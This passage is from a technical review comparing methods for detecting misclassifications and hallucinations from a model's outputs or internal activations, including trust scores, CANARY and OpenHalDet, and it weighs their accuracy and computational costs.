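Suppose the weight is 1 for cats and dogs and 0.1 for cats and trucks. An image with probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" scores 2 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, since each pair counts in both orders. An image with 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck" scores 0.042. MSP and DOCTOR give both predictions the same score, but Rel-U's score for the first is ten times as high, which marks it as much more suspicious.

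For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, Rel-U accepted 14.1% of mistakes, DOCTOR 14.3% and MSP 25.8%. The AUROCs were similar. Dadalto and colleagues had tuned a temperature and a gradient-based change to the image for both Rel-U and DOCTOR. In a separate test without either adjustment, Rel-U accepted 26.2% of mistakes and DOCTOR 24.3%, about the same as MSP. So better use of the probabilities alone did not produce most of the gain.

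### Adding one hidden layer to MSP

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of the trust score. It compares MSP with detectors that use the penultimate layer, on the same predictions from five ImageNet networks. It tests each network on 77 sets of unusual images: 75 with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, one of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and one of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

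The trust score's AUROC matched or beat that of MSP in only 17 of the 385 tests. For example, on the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the trust score reached 0.734 with the ConvNeXt-B network, compared with 0.698 for MSP.

Shin and Kim argue that distances in this layer mostly measure how well the classes are separated, which MSP already reflects. Their own method, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions of variation before it measures distance:

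1. Apply PCA to the penultimate activations of correctly classified training images, and discard the 512 directions with the most variation. In a vision transformer with 768 activations, 256 directions remain.
2. For a new image, measure the distance to the 100th-nearest of these training images in the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the MSP into percentiles among correct predictions on a validation set.
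4. Combine the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight tuned on the validation set. MSP received between 70% and 95% of the weight.

Step 1 discards the directions that trust scores with PCA usually keep. Using raw values may have hurt the combination in *ShiftGuard*, and Step 3 avoids this.

CANARY matched or beat MSP in 379 of the 385 tests and never fell more than 0.0002 below it. But the gains were small. The average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain, 0.028, was for EfficientNet-B4 on the renditions.

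The hidden layer helped most where MSP was weakest. Shin and Kim compared two vision transformers with the same architecture but different final training. The one whose MSP ranked ordinary validation images less well gained 0.0042, and the other gained 0.0008. The owner of a network can therefore roughly estimate the benefit before building a reference set, by checking how well MSP ranks validation images. But like a trust score in the penultimate layer, CANARY can't catch a mistake if the image looks typical of the wrong class in the hidden layer.

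### False statements by language models

A language model's errors are false statements rather than wrong class labels. Language models usually have no fixed list of classes, so a trust score can't measure the distance to the nearest other class. Researchers still face the question of whether access to the network's internals improves error detection.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some detectors use only the text, for example by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Others use the probabilities of the generated words, and a third group uses hidden states or attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. The paper tests all of them on the same answers, which another language model had labelled correct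 or false.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell shows the average for the detectors in the group, followed by the best detector's score.

| Task | Text only | Probabilities | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| Summarising | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
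| Writing code | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| Using software tools | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.93 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.64 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.73 |

The best detector with internal access scored highest on five of the six tasks, but the average one was often no better than detectors without that access. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the overall averages were almost equal: 0.661 for text only, 0.665 for probabilities and 0.659 for internal states. Two detectors with internal access scored 0.755 and 0.567 on that model, so the choice of method mattered far more than the level of access.

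Comparing the best detector from each group favours those with internal access. That group is the largest, so its winner is more likely to have benefited from luck. Some of its strongest members, such as SAPLMA and PRISM, also train on labelled true and false answers, while the detectors that use only text or probabilities don't. Labels don't fully explain the group's advantage, because MIND, another strong member, trains without them. But the benchmark has no equivalent of Chen and colleagues' output-only meta-model, so it can't separate the value of the hidden states from the value of the labels.

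A separate encoder is also an option for text. In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) use one to convert each word or part of a word in an answer into a list of numbers. They fit one linear rule to how these lists change through answers known to be true and another to how they change through false ones, then check which rule better predicts a new answer. In a sample of 300 answers, the main directions of the lists barely distinguished true from false, so a plain distance between lists might miss a difference in how they change.

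### A shortcut in image captions

Internal signals can also detect mistakes for a misleading reason. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six models describe 5,000 photographs and tested whether detectors could find the mentioned objects that weren't in the photographs. Two detectors used the output probabilities and five used hidden states or attention.

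The comparison also included a very simple rule, which treats an object as more suspicious the later it appears in the caption. Averaged over the six models, this rule had an AUROC of 0.80. The two output-based detectors had 0.70 and 0.72, and the five internal ones ranged from 0.73 to 0.81.

To test whether the internal detectors relied on position, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the sentences before an object and measured how much its score fell. They then replaced them with uninformative sentences of a similar kind, which removed the original content but kept the object in roughly the same position. For one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 93% and 98% of the fall for the two detectors based on attention, 67% and 20% for two others, and none for the fifth.

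The two attention detectors also performed nearly as well with a blank grey image in place of the photograph, so they were hardly using the picture. When the model had to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, false objects appeared earlier and both detectors did little better than guessing.

Adding the two detectors based on output probabilities to a combination of position and all five internal detectors raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.66 to 0.71.

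### What carries over to classifiers

A meta-model trained on an image classifier's mistakes could use the predicted class as a shortcut, much as one trained on captioning mistakes could use position in the caption. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 "cat" predictions, of which 20% are wrong, and 1,000 "truck" predictions, of which 4% are wrong. Trusting every "truck" prediction more than every "cat" prediction gives an AUROC of 0.69 without examining any image. If trucks later become harder to recognise, perhaps because the camera moves, this ranking fails.

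A detector with internal access should therefore have to beat both MSP and a ranking by predicted class, and it should be tested on data with a different mix of errors. The trust score doesn't train on mistakes, so it can't directly learn to rank by predicted class. It can still give some classes consistently lower scores, for example because their reference examples are more spread out.

The numbers from language models don't apply to classifiers, because a language model's hidden state can reflect whether the model has learned a fact, which has no clear counterpart in a classifier's layers. Language-model detectors that need several answers to the same question require some of the most computation, while those that reuse hidden states from a single answer usually require little. With a classifier, the extra computation comes mainly from using the reference set.

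### What each kind of trust score costs

Every trust score needs a reference set with class labels. It needs labelled mistakes only if they are used to choose a layer, an encoder or a setting. The other requirements depend on where the distances are measured.

| Where distance is measured | Access to the classifier | Extra work for each input | Work after the classifier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
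| Raw or PCA-compressed inputs | Predicted label | One search per class | Check the threshold again |
| A separate encoder | Predicted label | Run the encoder, then search | Check the threshold again |
| One hidden layer | Predicted label and activations | One search per class | Recompute the reference activations, filter again and check the layer and threshold |
| Several hidden layers | Predicted label and activations | One search per class at each layer | The same for every layer |

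Black-box use can require more computation than using the hidden layers, because a separate encoder is a second network that must run on every new image, while the classifier has already computed its own hidden activations.

A million reference images with 2,048 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up about 8.2 gigabytes. Compressing each list to 20 numbers reduces this to 80 megabytes and cuts the multiplications needed to compare a new image with every reference image from about 2 billion to about 20 million. Capelli and colleagues note that the activations of modern networks easily exceed a million numbers. At a million numbers per image, the same reference set would take up 4 terabytes.

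CANARY compares an image only with examples of its predicted class, while a trust score also requires finding the nearest other class, which on ImageNet means searching 999 more classes. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, CANARY's reference set takes up about 0.6 gigabytes and a check adds about 50 microseconds.

Learned detectors replace the search with training. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) uses activations from several layers of an image classifier and adds 1.3 million parameters, about 5% of the number in a ResNet-50. At four bytes each, they take up about 5 megabytes.

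But training a meta-model takes data that the classifier could have used. Chen and colleagues held back 20,000 of their 50,000 training images for the meta-models and tuning. They attribute their classifier's lower accuracy (90.4%, compared with 92.5% in the standard set-up) to the smaller training set. That is about 210 extra mistakes per 10,000 images, a large loss when the probes did no better than MSP.

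Recomputing the activations after an update also requires the original reference images, so a hospital that had to delete its scans after training could not rebuild a white-box score. Black-box distances stay the same after an update, but the new classifier makes different mistakes, so the old threshold may no longer suit it.

### Where internal access has made a difference

| Situation | Effect of internal access | Kind of detector |
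|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, correct training labels | None with boosted trees, worse with logistic regression | Learned from probes |
| Familiar images, 30% wrong training labels | AUROC of 0.88 instead of 0.80 | Learned from probes |
| Corrupted or unusual images | Usually worse than MSP | Trust score alone |
| Corrupted or unusual images | Small gains, larger where MSP is weak | Distance combined with MSP |
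| False statements by language models | Better with the best detectors, but not reliably on average | Mostly learned |

None of these experiments computes the same trust score on raw inputs, in a separate encoder and in each hidden layer for the same predictions. This comparison is most important for wrong training labels, because internal access helped most there, but random label noise also does the most damage to a nearest-neighbour distance. It would be worth testing the score with both the noisy training data and a small, carefully checked reference set. If the score worked only with the checked set, the benefit would depend on good labels as well as access to the layers.
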